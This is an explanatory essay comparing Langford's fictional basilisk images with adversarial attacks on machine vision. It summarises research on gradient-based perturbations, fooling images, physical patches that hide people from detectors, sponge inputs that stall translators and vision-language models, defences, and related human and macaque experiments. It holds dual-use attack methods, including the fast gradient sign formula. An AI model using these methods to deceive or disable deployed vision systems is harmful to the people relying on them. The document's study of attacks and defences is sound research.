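# David Langford's basilisks as an analogy for adversarial images in machine vision

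## What Langford's basilisks are and how the stories explain them

In four short works published between 1988 and 2000, the British science-fiction writer David Langford describes basilisks, images that crash the brain of anyone who sees them. Since 2013, researchers have built real images that mislead neural networks, the learning programs behind most machine vision. According to *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, such data "looks ordinary to humans" but looks radically different to the model.

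Langford, a former weapons physicist, borrowed the name from the legendary reptile that kills with a look. Roko's basilisk is a different idea, a thought experiment about a future AI that punishes people who knew it might exist and did not help to build it. This is why Charles Stross jokes in *dude you broke the future* (2018) that hearing of it dooms the listener to "AI hell".

### The four works

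Langford groups the four stories under the series label "BLIT/infoterrorist" in the *Langford Bibliography*. BLIT stands for Berryman Logical Imaging Technique, the method that the fictional scientist Vernon Berryman uses to make the images. Characters also use "BLIT" for the images themselves.

"BLIT" was published in the magazine *Interzone* in the autumn of 1988. Its main character, Robbo, is a terrorist who uses a stencil and spray can to paint a basilisk known as the Parrot on walls in a mostly Asian district. He wears "shatter-goggles", which blur and break up his view like a kaleidoscope, because the undistorted picture would kill him too. When the police catch him, four officers look at the stencil and die. Nobody can confirm that the stencil is a BLIT without being killed by it, so Robbo expects only a fine for graffiti. In his cell, though, he starts thinking about the fragments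 of the Parrot he has glimpsed through the goggles over many nights. He cannot stop his brain from fitting them together, and the completed picture kills him. The danger therefore lies in the pattern itself, which can kill someone who is only remembering it.

Langford puts extracts from a secret report between these scenes, and the word "basilisk" occurs in the story only in the report's classification stamp. One extract describes a popular magazine that invited its readers to draw a "Fractal Star" on their home computers, with catastrophic results for those who zoomed in on the wrong part. Another gives two guesses at why the images kill. They might be programs that a human brain cannot safely run, or they might cause the brain to produce poisons, which the report calls "memotoxins". The question remains unsettled because the images keep killing the researchers who could answer it.

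"What Happened at Cambridge IV" (1990) returns to the laboratory where the basilisks originated. Its narrator, the deputy director, is writing a suicide note. He is infatuated with Berryman and wants government money for Berryman's work on images that compel the brain's attention, so he stages a fake act of sabotage. The fire-prevention system seals off a room and kills Ceri Turner, a neurophysiologist who was recording her own neural activity. Berryman studies the recordings and tries to reproduce the "electromagnetic signature of death". The department cannot afford protective glasses, and the narrator finds him dead in his chair. Before looking at the screen himself, the narrator posts disks of the image data to people on a security watchlist, hoping to start a terrorist movement. The story differs from the other three because Berryman works from measurements of a dying brain and seems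 to rely little on any theorem.

The third piece appeared in the journal *Nature* in December 1999, as a parody of the lists of frequently asked questions that internet newsgroups used to keep. In the *comp.basilisk FAQ*, which Langford revised for the web in 2006, many countries impose a mandatory death penalty for posting image files, and websites have gone back to plain text. The Parrot is now catalogued as B-1, and its nickname comes from the shape that remains when the image is blurred enough to view safely. Laboratories in California and Massachusetts have produced B-2 and B-3. Very asymmetric basilisks such as B-756 kill only in their original form or only in mirror image, depending on which hemisphere of the victim's brain is dominant. Two families of basilisks occur in the Mandelbrot set, a famous fractal, at extreme magnification, so nobody had to design them.

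"Different Kinds of Darkness" followed in *The Magazine of Fantasy & Science Fiction* in January 2000 and won a Hugo Award. In the story, a terrorist has killed millions by showing the Parrot on live television, so some parents have agreed to have chips put in their children's optic nerves. The chips black out any place where a basilisk might be hanging, including everywhere outdoors beyond the school's high walls. Adults still see these places normally, but no torch can light them for the children.

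A club of pupils who know none of this find a strange picture in the school photocopier and dare one another to stare at it. The picture is the Trembler, a basilisk that causes convulsions without killing. Some countries put it on large posters for riot control, and the school shows it to leavers for two seconds under medical supervision. Khalid, who founded the club, lasts eighteen seconds and later twenty. Jonathan works up from eight to more than ten. Harry, a newcomer with borderline epilepsy, has a fit as soon as he looks. Then someone pins the Parrot to the school door. It kills the caretaker at once, but Jonathan, who sees it while crumpling up the paper, passes out and survives. His teacher, Mr. Whitcutt, compares the children's game to vaccination, because practice on a weak basilisk has protected Jonathan against a lethal one that looks very different.

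### How an image is supposed to stop a brain

Langford gives the fullest explanation in the FAQ, where he attributes it to a popular-science article by Berryman. Berryman assumes that the human mind is a formal, deterministic computing system, one that moves between states by fixed rules. He then uses a variant of Gödel's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, to argue that there are thoughts such a system is "physically or logically incapable of thinking", and that one of these thoughts would crash it. A person would presumably never arrive at such a thought unaided, because that would mean thinking it. Berryman gets round this by turning the thought into a picture. People can decline to follow an argument, but the optic nerves carry whatever is in front of the eyes to the brain, which starts processing it before the victim can object, and then stops working.

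Mr. Whitcutt gives his maths class a similar explanation with fewer caveats. He says Gödel and Turing showed that every computer has some problems that "will crash it and stop it dead". Berryman wondered whether some problem would do that to a human brain, searched for one, and found it.

In 2012 Langford told Liptak, in *Author Spotlight*, that he had been thinking about basilisks since reading Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), a popular book about logic, art and minds. Hofstadter illustrates Gödel's theorem with a record that nobody can play, because its vibrations shake the record player apart. In the book's dialogue, a crab keeps buying better players, and a tortoise makes a new record to destroy each one. Crude players survive because they cannot reproduce the notes that would break them. After reading the book, Langford began to wonder about images that "the human optical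 software can't process".

Langford named another source in an essay from around the turn of the century, *What if ... the human brain could be hacked into?* Besides Hofstadter, he had read a good deal about "the imperfections of pattern-recognition software", and the two ideas met "in a blaze of implausibility". People who compare basilisks with adversarial images rarely mention this source. They should, because it partly explains the resemblance, since Langford took a known weakness of pattern-recognition software and imagined it in a person.

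### What Gödel and Turing proved

Mr. Whitcutt's version of the mathematics is wrong, and the explanation in the FAQ has the same fault.

Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that certain systems of mathematical proof must have gaps. If a system has axioms and rules that a machine could check, never leads to a contradiction, and is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, then there is some statement about whole numbers that it can neither prove nor disprove. This gap does not affect anything the system can prove. In Hofstadter's fable, the wrecked record player stands for a truth that the system cannot prove. Langford's essay treats the metaphor as a real event, describing Gödel's construction as a Trojan Horse that "crashes the system of mathematical proof itself".

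Some programs finish and others run for ever. The halting problem, as VoegelinView's *the halting problem* describes it, is whether one program could determine which will happen for every other program and every input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such program exists. If one did, a programmer could write a second program that runs the first to predict its own behaviour and then does the opposite. If the prediction is that it will stop, it loops for ever, and if the prediction is that it will loop, it stops. The prediction is wrong either way, so no predictor can always be right.

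Neither proof implies that every computer has an input that crashes it. That claim is false, because a program that ignores its input, prints a zero and stops will never crash. A programmer can also ensure that almost any program stops by adding a counter that ends the run after a million steps and reports failure.

On a charitable reading, Mr. Whitcutt uses "computer" to mean a general-purpose machine that runs whatever program it gets. Some inputs will keep such a machine busy for ever. An instruction to repeat the same instruction is enough, and showing this doesn't require Gödel's or Turing's theorem. But for a picture to do the same to a brain, seeing the picture would have to amount to running it as a program. The secret report in "BLIT" assumes this when it mentions programs that human brains cannot safely run. The stories' explanation depends almost entirely on this assumption, which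 neither theorem supports.

Even an endless loop in the visual system should not kill the victim. A looping machine is stuck but undamaged, and a person's heart and lungs would keep working while the visual system was stuck. The 1988 "memotoxins" sound like the sillier of the report's two guesses, but they would at least explain the death.

Gödel's own conclusion about what his work meant for minds was much milder than Berryman's. In a 1951 lecture he argued, roughly, that if human mathematical reasoning is perfectly consistent, then either no computer program can accurately simulate it or some true statement about arithmetic lies forever beyond it. That condition is demanding, since people often contradict themselves. *Incompleteness for stably sound Turing machines* (2020) replaces perfect consistency with a looser standard that is meant to fit real human beings. It shows that no machine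 can meet that standard, be computable, and also settle the truth of every arithmetic statement in the same stable way. A mind under such a limit would fail to know something, but it would not crash on being shown it.

None of this proves that basilisks are impossible. Real programs crash constantly, usually because some input triggers a programmer's mistake, and logic alone can't rule out comparable faults in the brain. But such a fault would be a fact about human brains in particular, and people would have to discover it by studying them. Of Langford's two sources, only the one about imperfect pattern-recognition software might still explain how basilisks work.

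### What Langford has said about machines

Langford also wrote the *Basilisks* entry in the online *Encyclopedia of Science Fiction*. There he describes the "now common" metaphor of a basilisk as a data input which "halts or crashes the mind's computational processes". He credits an earlier version to Christopher Cherniak, whose story "The Riddle of the Universe and Its Solution" (1978) concerns a riddle that puts everyone who identifies it into a coma. One character tentatively describes the riddle as "the Gödel sentence for the human Turing machine". Hofstadter reprinted the story in a 1981 anthology he edited with the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Langford's entry also covers Lovecraft, Monty Python and a chess opening that drives the players mad, but it contains nothing about machine vision, although it was last updated in March 2025, more than a decade after the first adversarial images.

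Langford does not seem to have commented on adversarial images anywhere else. On a page of links to his online writing, he lists other novelists' borrowings from him: Greg Egan's "Langford Mind-Erasing Fractal Basilisk", Ken MacLeod's "Langford visual hack" and several references by Stross. MacLeod's heroine decides that the hack is only a rumour, which keeps wasting people's time because they can never quite rule it out. Langford wrote in the earlier essay that he hoped she was right. Others have been keener to find out whether such an image is possible, including the person who started a hackerspace page titled "Towards computing a BLIT".

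## How adversarial images mislead machines, and how far they resemble basilisks

Computing an image that misleads a machine is much easier than computing a BLIT, because researchers can read every number inside the machine but can't read a brain that way. The machine is usually a classifier, a program that takes an image and returns a label with a score.

### What a classifier computes

A classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers. A common format has 224 rows of 224 pixels, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, which makes 150,528 numbers. The first layer of a neural network multiplies these by stored numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple rule such as replacing negative totals with zero, and passes the new list to the next layer, which does the same. The last layer produces a score for every label the network can assign, and the network picks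 the label with the highest score.

During training, a program feeds the network labelled pictures and calculates the loss, a number that grows as the score for the correct label falls. The program uses the gradient to determine which way to adjust each weight to reduce the loss. The gradient is a list with one entry per weight, each giving the rate at which the loss would change if that weight rose slightly.

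An attacker does the same calculation but leaves the weights alone and changes the picture. Each entry in the gradient now belongs to one colour value in one pixel. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, reduced the attack to one line, the fast gradient sign method:

x' = x + ε·sign(∇J)

Here x is the original picture, written as a list of numbers, and x' is the altered one. J is the loss, and ∇J is its gradient with respect to x. The sign function replaces each entry of the gradient with +1 if raising that value would raise the loss, −1 if it would lower it, and 0 if it would make no difference. ε is the most that any pixel may change. Almost every value therefore changes by ε, in whichever direction makes the network more wrong.

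A one-layer classifier shows why such small changes matter. Suppose its score is a weighted sum of 150,528 inputs, every weight has size 0.01 (some positive, some negative), and ε is 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary digital image. If each input moves in the direction of its weight's sign, each one adds about 0.00004 to the score, for a total of 150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255, or about 5.9. If each input moves in a random direction instead, most contributions cancel, and the total is typically only √150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255, or about 0.015. Every input changes by the same amount in both cases, but the score moves nearly 400 times as far in the first. If the score is the logarithm of the odds, as it is in many classifiers, adding 5.9 is enough to raise a label's probability from 5 to 95 per cent.

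### Perturbations, fooling images and patches

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues made the 2013 discovery with a slower search, described in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They looked for the smallest change to a correctly labelled picture that would make AlexNet, then a leading network, return a label of their choice. They chose "ostrich" and got it for a varied set of pictures without ostriches. The average change was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1. In tests on handwritten digits, random noise that made the digits hardly readable still left accuracy at 51 per cent, while perturbations from the search, about a sixteenth as strong, reduced it to zero.

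Some perturbations also fooled networks other than the one they were built on, an effect researchers call transfer. Between pairs of digit classifiers, the transfer rate ranged from 2 to 87 per cent.

The fast gradient sign method made such attacks quick to compute. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to change each pixel by up to a quarter of the full range, which is visible but leaves digits easy to read. One network then mislabelled 89.4 per cent of its test digits, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) showed that a single faint perturbation could make a network mislabel most of the photographs to which an attacker added it.

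Fooling images are made without a starting photograph. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) produced them with an evolutionary algorithm, which makes random changes to a population of images and keeps those with the highest scores for each label. When the algorithm changed individual pixels, the images looked like static and their median score was only about 22 per cent after 20,000 generations, though images for 45 of the 1,000 labels reached 99 per cent. When the images came from a formula that favoured symmetry and repetition, the median was 88 per cent after 5,000 generations. These patterns often contained some features of the real object. The "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, and the "starfish" was orange on blue. The team entered some of the images in a competition at the University of Wyoming Art Museum, which accepted and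 displayed them.

In *Adversarial Patch* (2017), Brown, Mané and colleagues did not try to hide their changes to the image. They designed a sticker to raise the score for "toaster" on average across many photographs, positions, sizes and rotations. A network labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97 per cent confidence, but "toaster" with 99 per cent confidence when the sticker was on the table. Pasting in a picture of a real toaster worked much less well. They argue that a classifier which must give each picture one label learns to pick out the most conspicuous object, and that the patch is more conspicuous to the network than any real object.

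### How each compares with a basilisk

| | Basilisk | Perturbation | Fooling image | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible or hidden | Visible | Usually hidden | Visible | Visible |
| One target or many | Almost anyone who looks | Built on one network, with very uneven transfer | Built on one network; about a fifth transfer to a different design | Can be built on several networks at once, for use in any scene |
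| Survival in print and at an angle | Works as a stencil, a poster or a television picture | Sometimes survives printing | Founding tests used digital files | Designed for both, within limits |
| Knowledge of the target needed | A theory of minds, or in one story recordings of a dying brain | The network's weights, or those of a similar network | The network's scores are enough | The weights of some networks, not necessarily the target's |
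| Effect | Death or convulsions | Wrong label | Confident label for a meaningless pattern | Wrong label or missed object |

The patch is the closest match in form to the stencilled Parrot. Both are visible patterns that someone can copy and display against any background without knowing who will pass by. Brown and colleagues pointed out that attackers could share a patch online for others to print. They also thought people who noticed one might take it for art, which is similar to Robbo's position when the police can prove nothing worse than graffiti.

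Langford's Parrot, however, is far more reliable than Brown and colleagues' printed sticker. They advised keeping the sticker within 20 degrees of upright, and it fooled a commercial app only when it filled a large part of the picture.

Recent physical tests give mixed results. In *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025) used patches to try to hide people from a detector, a program that finds objects in a picture and draws boxes round them. On digital images, their best patch cut the detector's precision score from 100 to 16, while a patch of random pixels cut it only to 92. They also displayed the patches on a screen in front of life-size cardboard cutouts of celebrities and filmed them from 2 to 9 metres away and from up to 45 degrees to either side. The effect generally faded with distance, but erratically. The patches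 failed in most trials where a real person moved or turned. The physical results against detectors other than the one used to build the patches were too weak to report.

Other tests have had more success. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports high success rates in 20 trials at each combination of distance and angle. In a small trial in *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026), a printed patch made a detector label a bottle "chair" from straight ahead and "TV monitor" from a slight angle. With two other bottles, the patch shifted the bounding box but the label stayed correct. *AdvScene* (2026) suggests that results vary in this way because the patch is fixed once someone has put it up, while the camera's path, the distance and the target's pose keep changing. Testing from a few favourable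 camera positions can therefore make a patch look more effective than it is.

Newer network designs haven't removed the problem. Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers*, tested patches on four transformer networks, a type that has replaced older designs in many systems. The patches made the networks miss between 40 and 99.97 per cent of the people in the test images. However, these were digital tests with large patches, so they provide little evidence of how a printed patch on a wall would perform.

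### The nearest thing to a crash

None of the three kinds has an effect close to a basilisk's. A standard feedforward classifier passes numbers once from the first layer to the last, and its design fixes how many multiplications and additions it performs on any picture. An adversarial image changes the results of these calculations, but it cannot add steps or cause an endless loop. The network returns the wrong label in the usual time and then processes the next picture normally.

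Other machines do take longer on some inputs than on others. *Sponge Examples* (Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) describes inputs built to waste as much time and energy as possible. Text models were the most vulnerable. A translation program keeps adding words until it produces an end marker, so an input that delays the marker keeps the program running. Time and energy often rose about thirtyfold. With an input of only 50 characters, Microsoft's Azure translator took up to six seconds to do a job that normally took a thousandth of a second.

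Sponge examples had very little effect on image classifiers. The classifiers took a fixed number of steps, so the attackers could only target chips that save energy by skipping multiplications by zero. Pictures that produced fewer zeros raised energy use by 1 to 3 per cent on a simulated chip. The team also sometimes overheated real graphics processors enough to crash their driver software. Text probably caused these crashes, because the images' effect on those processors was too small to measure reliably.

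Object detectors are more exposed, because they propose many overlapping boxes and then discard the duplicates. In *Phantom Sponges*, Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues (2022) made a perturbation that adds many phantom objects, so the detector takes longer to discard duplicates. It still finds the real objects, which makes the attack harder to notice.

Vision-language models, which respond to pictures in words, have the same weakness as the translator. The perturbations in *LingoLoop Attack* (2025) suppress the end marker and make such a model repeat itself until it reaches its maximum output. *ChronoPatch* (2026) produces a similar effect with a patch, and the attacker only needs to see the model's final answers. On one standard collection of photographs, the patch increased response times by 48 to 293 per cent, and one model's answers came close to the limit of 1,024 tokens (word fragments).

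An image that makes a model babble at least resembles Langford's basilisks, but the output limit stops the babbling, and the model can then process the next request. Shumailov and colleagues similarly propose countering sponge examples in general by cutting off any input that uses more than a set amount of time or energy and returning an error message.

### Goggles, chips and practice

The defences in the stories have rough counterparts in machine vision. Robbo's goggles correspond to blurring or shrinking a picture before the classifier receives it. This mixes neighbouring colours and weakens fine patterns, as distance does to a printed patch. Attackers can respond with coarser patterns. Bagley and colleagues built their patches from larger blocks of colour for this reason, and the patches outperformed an older, finer one on the detector used to train them.

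The chips in the children's optic nerves correspond to a filter that blocks or cleans suspicious images. Some filters look for signs of tampering, and others use an image generator to redraw the picture as something more ordinary. Filters can help, but attackers have kept finding ways round defences of all kinds. Langford's chips black out whole places, so they don't have to recognise a basilisk, but a classifier that refused every unfamiliar picture would be too restrictive to be of much use, however safe it was.

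The children's practice with the Trembler corresponds to adversarial training, in which a network learns from correctly labelled adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to cut the error rate on perturbed digits from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent. Training on random noise of the same size left the error rate at 86.2 per cent, so the training has to use crafted images. When the trained network did make a mistake, its average confidence was still 81.4 per cent.

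Nguyen and colleagues tried a related method with fooling images, teaching networks to put them in a separate category. For a network trained on photographs, the median score of newly evolved images fell from 88 to 12 per cent. For a network trained on digits, 15 rounds of retraining did not help. However, the photograph network had partly learned to spot the formula behind the images, and it also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures made with the same kind of formula into the fooling category.

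Adversarial training has since improved and is now the main defence. One of the strongest networks in Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli's *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) correctly labels about 71 per cent of small test pictures when an attack can change each pixel by up to 8/255 of its range. Jonathan's practice on the Trembler carried over to the Parrot, but a network's protection can fail against changes larger than those it trained on. Brown and colleagues also warned that defences against faint perturbations might not stop a patch.

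### Why the images exist

Researchers still disagree about why networks have this weakness. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks respond to small changes in a mostly linear way, as the one-layer classifier does, so thousands of tiny changes add up. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested an assumption behind this. Many networks are exactly linear within small regions of the space of possible images, and the theory predicts that a picture and its adversarial version will lie in the same region. In the tests they lay in different regions, and the networks were less linear in the adversarial direction than in a random one. The arithmetic of the one-layer example is still correct, but it can't fully explain the weakness of deep networks.

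Another theory is that networks rely on patterns that help to predict the label but that people can't perceive. Salvatore and colleagues think this is incomplete and offer a geometric explanation. They take all the images to which a network gives a particular label with more than 90 per cent confidence, and estimate the set's dimensions, the number of independent directions in which it spreads out. For small pictures made of 3,072 numbers, a standard network's set for one label has about 3,060 dimensions, while the set of real photographs of the same thing has roughly 10 to 20. For pictures made of 150,528 numbers, the network's set has more than 130,000 dimensions and the set of real photographs has about 20. CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, shows the same mismatch, and a caption of random letters produces as large a set as "a photo of a bedroom".

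Images sampled from these huge sets nearly always look like static, so on this account most of the sets' members are fooling images and few are recognisable photographs. The geometry would also explain perturbations. A set of "cat" images that spreads in nearly every direction will pass close to any photograph of a dog, just as a block that almost fills a room is close to every point in it, while a thread can be far from some points. In a simplified model, the average squared distance from a random image to the set is roughly (D − d)/6, plus a term that depends on the set's size, where D is the number of inputs and d is the set's dimension, so the distance shrinks as d grows. Langford's basilisks are rare enough to have catalogue numbers, but images that mislead a standard network lie close to almost every picture.

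Salvatore and colleagues tested this on 18 networks. The networks that resisted perturbations better had sets with fewer dimensions, and these sets lay further from random images. Even the most resistant networks had sets with about 250 dimensions, but a few images sampled from one of these sets looked recognisably like horses, dogs and deer.

This is good evidence that robustness and low dimension go together, though it doesn't prove that one causes the other, since adversarial training might produce both. The human side of the comparison is weaker because the figure of about 20 comes from measuring photographs, and nobody measured the full set of images that a person would confidently call a cat. That set would also include drawings and photographs with a little static added in any direction, so it might have many more dimensions than the photographs do.

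## What experiments show about crafted images and living brains

Nobody can compute a gradient for a human brain, so experimenters who want to mislead a person with a crafted image have to design it using artificial neural networks and hope that it works on people too. With monkeys, they can also implant electrodes and record how individual cells respond.

### A glimpse of a perturbed picture

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, built perturbations to fool ten networks at once, because an image that fools several networks is more likely to fool another. Before a picture reached each network, a filter blurred it towards its edges, roughly as the eye does. Thirty-eight people then saw photographs for 63 or 71 milliseconds each. Ten high-contrast random patterns followed each photograph to interrupt further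 processing, and the person pressed a button to choose between two labels (cat or dog, spider or snake, or broccoli or cabbage). The perturbations could change each pixel by up to 32 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, which is enough for people to notice.

Any perturbation that strong makes a picture worse, and people might make more mistakes for that reason alone. The team therefore compared each perturbation with a copy that they turned upside down before adding it to the photograph. The copy is just as strong but no longer lines up with the picture. The upside-down copies changed the answers of two networks outside the original ten less than 1.5 per cent of the time, while the upright versions fooled them 57 to 89 per cent of the time. People also made more mistakes with the upright versions, though the gap was far smaller. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and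 machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports what seem to be the same data and puts the gap at 4 to 9 percentage points.

In another condition, neither available answer was correct. A person sorting cats from dogs might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog", with a slightly higher pixel limit of 40. People chose the targeted animal more often than chance, so the perturbation did more than hide the right answer. This bias was statistically significant only when they answered quickly.

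People generally gave the right label when they could look for as long as they liked. In a later online version of the cat-and-dog test, which had no time limit, about 50 people mislabelled 13.5 per cent of the perturbed pictures and 8.9 per cent of the controls. Veerabadran and colleagues concede that perturbations of this strength may simply cover up parts of the animal.

### "Which is more cat-like?"

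To avoid that problem, Veerabadran and colleagues used much fainter perturbations, with limits from 2 to 16 on the change to each pixel, and let people look for as long as they wanted. Each of their three main experiments had about 390 participants. In one, participants saw two nearly identical copies of a photograph, such as one of an omelette. One copy was perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards a different label. Participants had to say which copy looked more like a cat or, in other rounds, more like the other label. This is a good control, because someone who always picked the more distorted copy would do well on one question and badly on the other.

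People made the choice the networks predicted slightly more than half the time, with an average bias somewhere between 3 and 7 percentage points above chance across the three experiments. In the omelette experiment with a pixel limit of 2, people made the predicted choice on 52 per cent of trials, while a network that was not used to build the perturbations made it on 85.3 per cent.

A result of 52 per cent could come from people having a usable hint on 4 trials in every 100 and guessing on the other 96. Elsayed and Mozer say in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (2024) that participants usually felt they were choosing arbitrarily. People made few mistakes when naming what was in a single picture, even at a pixel limit of 16. The experiments show that some of the information in a perturbation reaches the brain and can tip a choice between two bad answers, a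 much smaller effect than making people misperceive a picture.

In a further experiment, participants compared pictures perturbed using a transformer with pictures perturbed using an older kind of network, and they reliably judged the transformer's pictures to be more like the target. People may have been responding to edges, since the transformer's perturbations tended to follow the edges of objects, while the older network's looked more like noise.

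### Guessing what the machine saw

Fooling images have no original subject for people to recognise, so Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, asked people to work out which labels a machine had given the images. In the first of their eight experiments, 200 people saw 48 of Nguyen and colleagues' patterns, each with the network's label and a random one. They picked the network's label 74 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. When all 48 labels were on the screen at once, 88 per cent of people did better than chance.

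People can predict a mistake without making it. Someone who sees red stitching on a white background, for example, can guess "baseball" without seeing a baseball. Zhou and Firestone anticipated this objection and ran a version of the experiment that just asked "What is this?" The results hardly changed. But people still had to choose from the same 48 labels, so they may have been picking the least bad one.

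Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed the data in a reply, *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* The figure of 88 per cent is a share of people, and a person needed to match only 2 of the 48 labels to be counted as agreeing with the machine. They calculate that people choosing at random would score about 45 per cent by that method. Average agreement with the machine was only about 10 per cent in both 48-label versions, where chance is 2 per cent, and none of the 335 participants agreed with it on a majority of the images. Some of the agreement came from images that resemble the object the machine named, such as a chain-link fence.

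They also tested whether people were using superficial clues. A network had labelled a picture with a bright orange curve "volcano", with more than 99 per cent confidence. They offered people "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" as alternatives, which might all have a similar curve. Across ten pictures with alternatives chosen this way, 100 people agreed with the network 28.5 per cent of the time, barely above the 25 per cent expected by chance. With random alternatives, another 100 people agreed 49.8 per cent of the time. On a new set of static-like images, agreement was no better than chance. The reply is convincing. People can pick up some of the colours and textures that networks use, but Zhou and Firestone's results give little reason to think that people see the objects.

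### Wormholes between categories

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, got far larger effects by using adversarially trained networks to make their images. They showed 119 people online each picture for 200 milliseconds and asked them to choose among nine kinds of animal. With perturbations from the most effective network, about 90 per cent of answers no longer matched the original animal. When the team targeted a particular animal, people chose it about 60 per cent of the time, against 11 per cent by chance. Perturbations from an ordinary network had almost no effect at the same strength, and blending in part of a photograph of the target animal also had almost none. Disruption was about equally strong at viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds.

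The team calls these short routes from one category to another "wormholes". They limited the total change to an image rather than the change to each pixel. They squared the change to every colour value, added the squares, took the square root, and kept the result below 30, with colour values running from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over 150,528 values, that limit is 30/√150,528, or about 0.077 per value, which is about 20 levels out of 255. Two ordinary photographs typically differ by 130 on the same measure, so a wormhole is short by comparison, but it is about ten times as strong as the faintest perturbations in the omelette experiment.

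If the perturbation has drawn a recognisable dog's face, "dog" may be a fair description of the picture, and people who gave that answer may not have been fooled. Elsayed and colleagues found that people with enough time still gave the original label, which suggests that their images had not become pictures of something else. Gaziv and colleagues can't make the same argument, because longer viewing made so little difference to their results. Their images look more like pictures redrawn with very small changes than like a glitch in human vision. It is still surprising that such small changes are enough, because random noise of the same overall size leaves people able to recognise the animal.

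Adversarial training probably matters because an attack strengthens whatever features the network uses to classify an image. An ordinary network relies partly on faint patterns that people don't notice, so an attacker can raise its score for "dog" without drawing anything doglike. During adversarial training, those patterns keep changing while the correct label stays the same, so the network has to depend more on features that a small change can't erase, such as outlines and parts of animals. An attack must then alter features that people use too. Of networks trained against changes of size 1, 3 and 10, the one trained at size 3 shifted people's answers most efficiently. Even so, a perturbation had to be about twice as strong to disrupt people as much as it disrupted a network of the same kind.

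Similar effects may occur at the limits researchers use to test networks. In standard tests, they assume that changing each pixel by up to 8/255 of its range never alters what a person sees. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) disputes this, because attacks within that limit on one robust network "not infrequently" seemed to change the picture for people too. This observation is informal, and a proper test would need viewers who did not know what the attack was meant to do.

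Robust networks do not generally classify images as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to find pictures that two robust networks confidently classified differently, for example one as "lion" and the other as "race car". Sixty people judged 1,008 of these pictures without a time limit, with ten people judging each picture. A person's choice matched the majority choice of the picture's other viewers about 86 per cent of the time. The four networks tested matched people's choices only 48.6 to 51.3 per cent of the time.

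Those last figures are weaker evidence against the four networks than they seem, because two of the networks disagreed about each picture and a person could agree with only one, so the average for the four had to be about 50 per cent. The experiment does show that none of the four was clearly closer to human judgement than the others. Better evidence comes from 17 other robust networks that had no part in making the pictures. They agreed with individual people 67.3 per cent of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3 per cent of the time. Adversarial training controls how a network responds to images close to ordinary photographs, and these pictures were further from them.

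Some machine-made images cause a clear misperception. In *Motion Illusions Generated Using Predictive Neural Networks Also Fool Humans*, Sinapayen and Watanabe (2021) used a network that predicts the next frame of a video to evolve still patterns in which it predicted movement. In a survey added to the paper in March 2025, they showed 293 people ten images, including two well-known illusions and a control, and they report that the new illusions worked. Viewers can know that such a picture is still and continue to see it move. People had already been designing such illusions for decades, and the program reinvented some of them.

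### Driving single cells in monkeys

Experiments on macaques come closer to attacking a brain directly. In the best-known one, published in 2019, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo used electrodes in V4, a region midway through the visual system. *Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience* explains the general method. Researchers train a network to predict how a cell will respond to ordinary pictures, then use it to design a picture that should make the cell fire as fast as possible. They test the prediction by showing the picture to the animal. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize* describes what appears to be the data from this experiment, recorded from three macaques that saw 640 natural-looking pictures as well as the synthetic ones, each between 31 and 51 times. The designed pictures drove chosen sites to unusually high activity.

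Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, used no model of the cell. They started with 40 random textures and showed each to a monkey for 100 milliseconds while recording from a site in the inferior temporal cortex, a later stage of the visual system. A program kept the ten images that produced the most firing, bred 30 new ones, and repeated the process for up to 250 generations. This took one to three hours, depending on how long the monkey would keep looking. The closest method in Langford's stories is in "What Happened at Cambridge IV", where Berryman also works from recordings of a brain.

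The team ran 46 of these experiments in six monkeys, and the response to the evolving images changed significantly in 45, nearly always upwards. Responses to ordinary reference pictures, mixed in as a control, stayed steady or fell slightly. Responses to the best evolved image and the best reference picture differed significantly in 25 experiments, and the evolved image produced the stronger response in 24 of them. Some of these evolved images looked like parts of faces or bodies, while others looked like nothing in particular. One site responded slightly more strongly to photographs of a person who looked after the monkeys, wearing a mask and gown, than to the evolved images.

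The evolved images looked strange, but later work used changes that are hard to see. Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, recorded from small groups of sites in the brains of three macaques. They used an adversarially trained network to design perturbations for ordinary photographs, meant to raise activity at one site without changing it at neighbouring sites. At one site, 50 unaltered photographs produced between 54 and 294 electrical spikes a second, and the perturbed versions averaged 514. Activity at the other six sites in the group changed much less. In another test, the team used six sites to reproduce the MIT logo as a pattern of activity, one column at a time.

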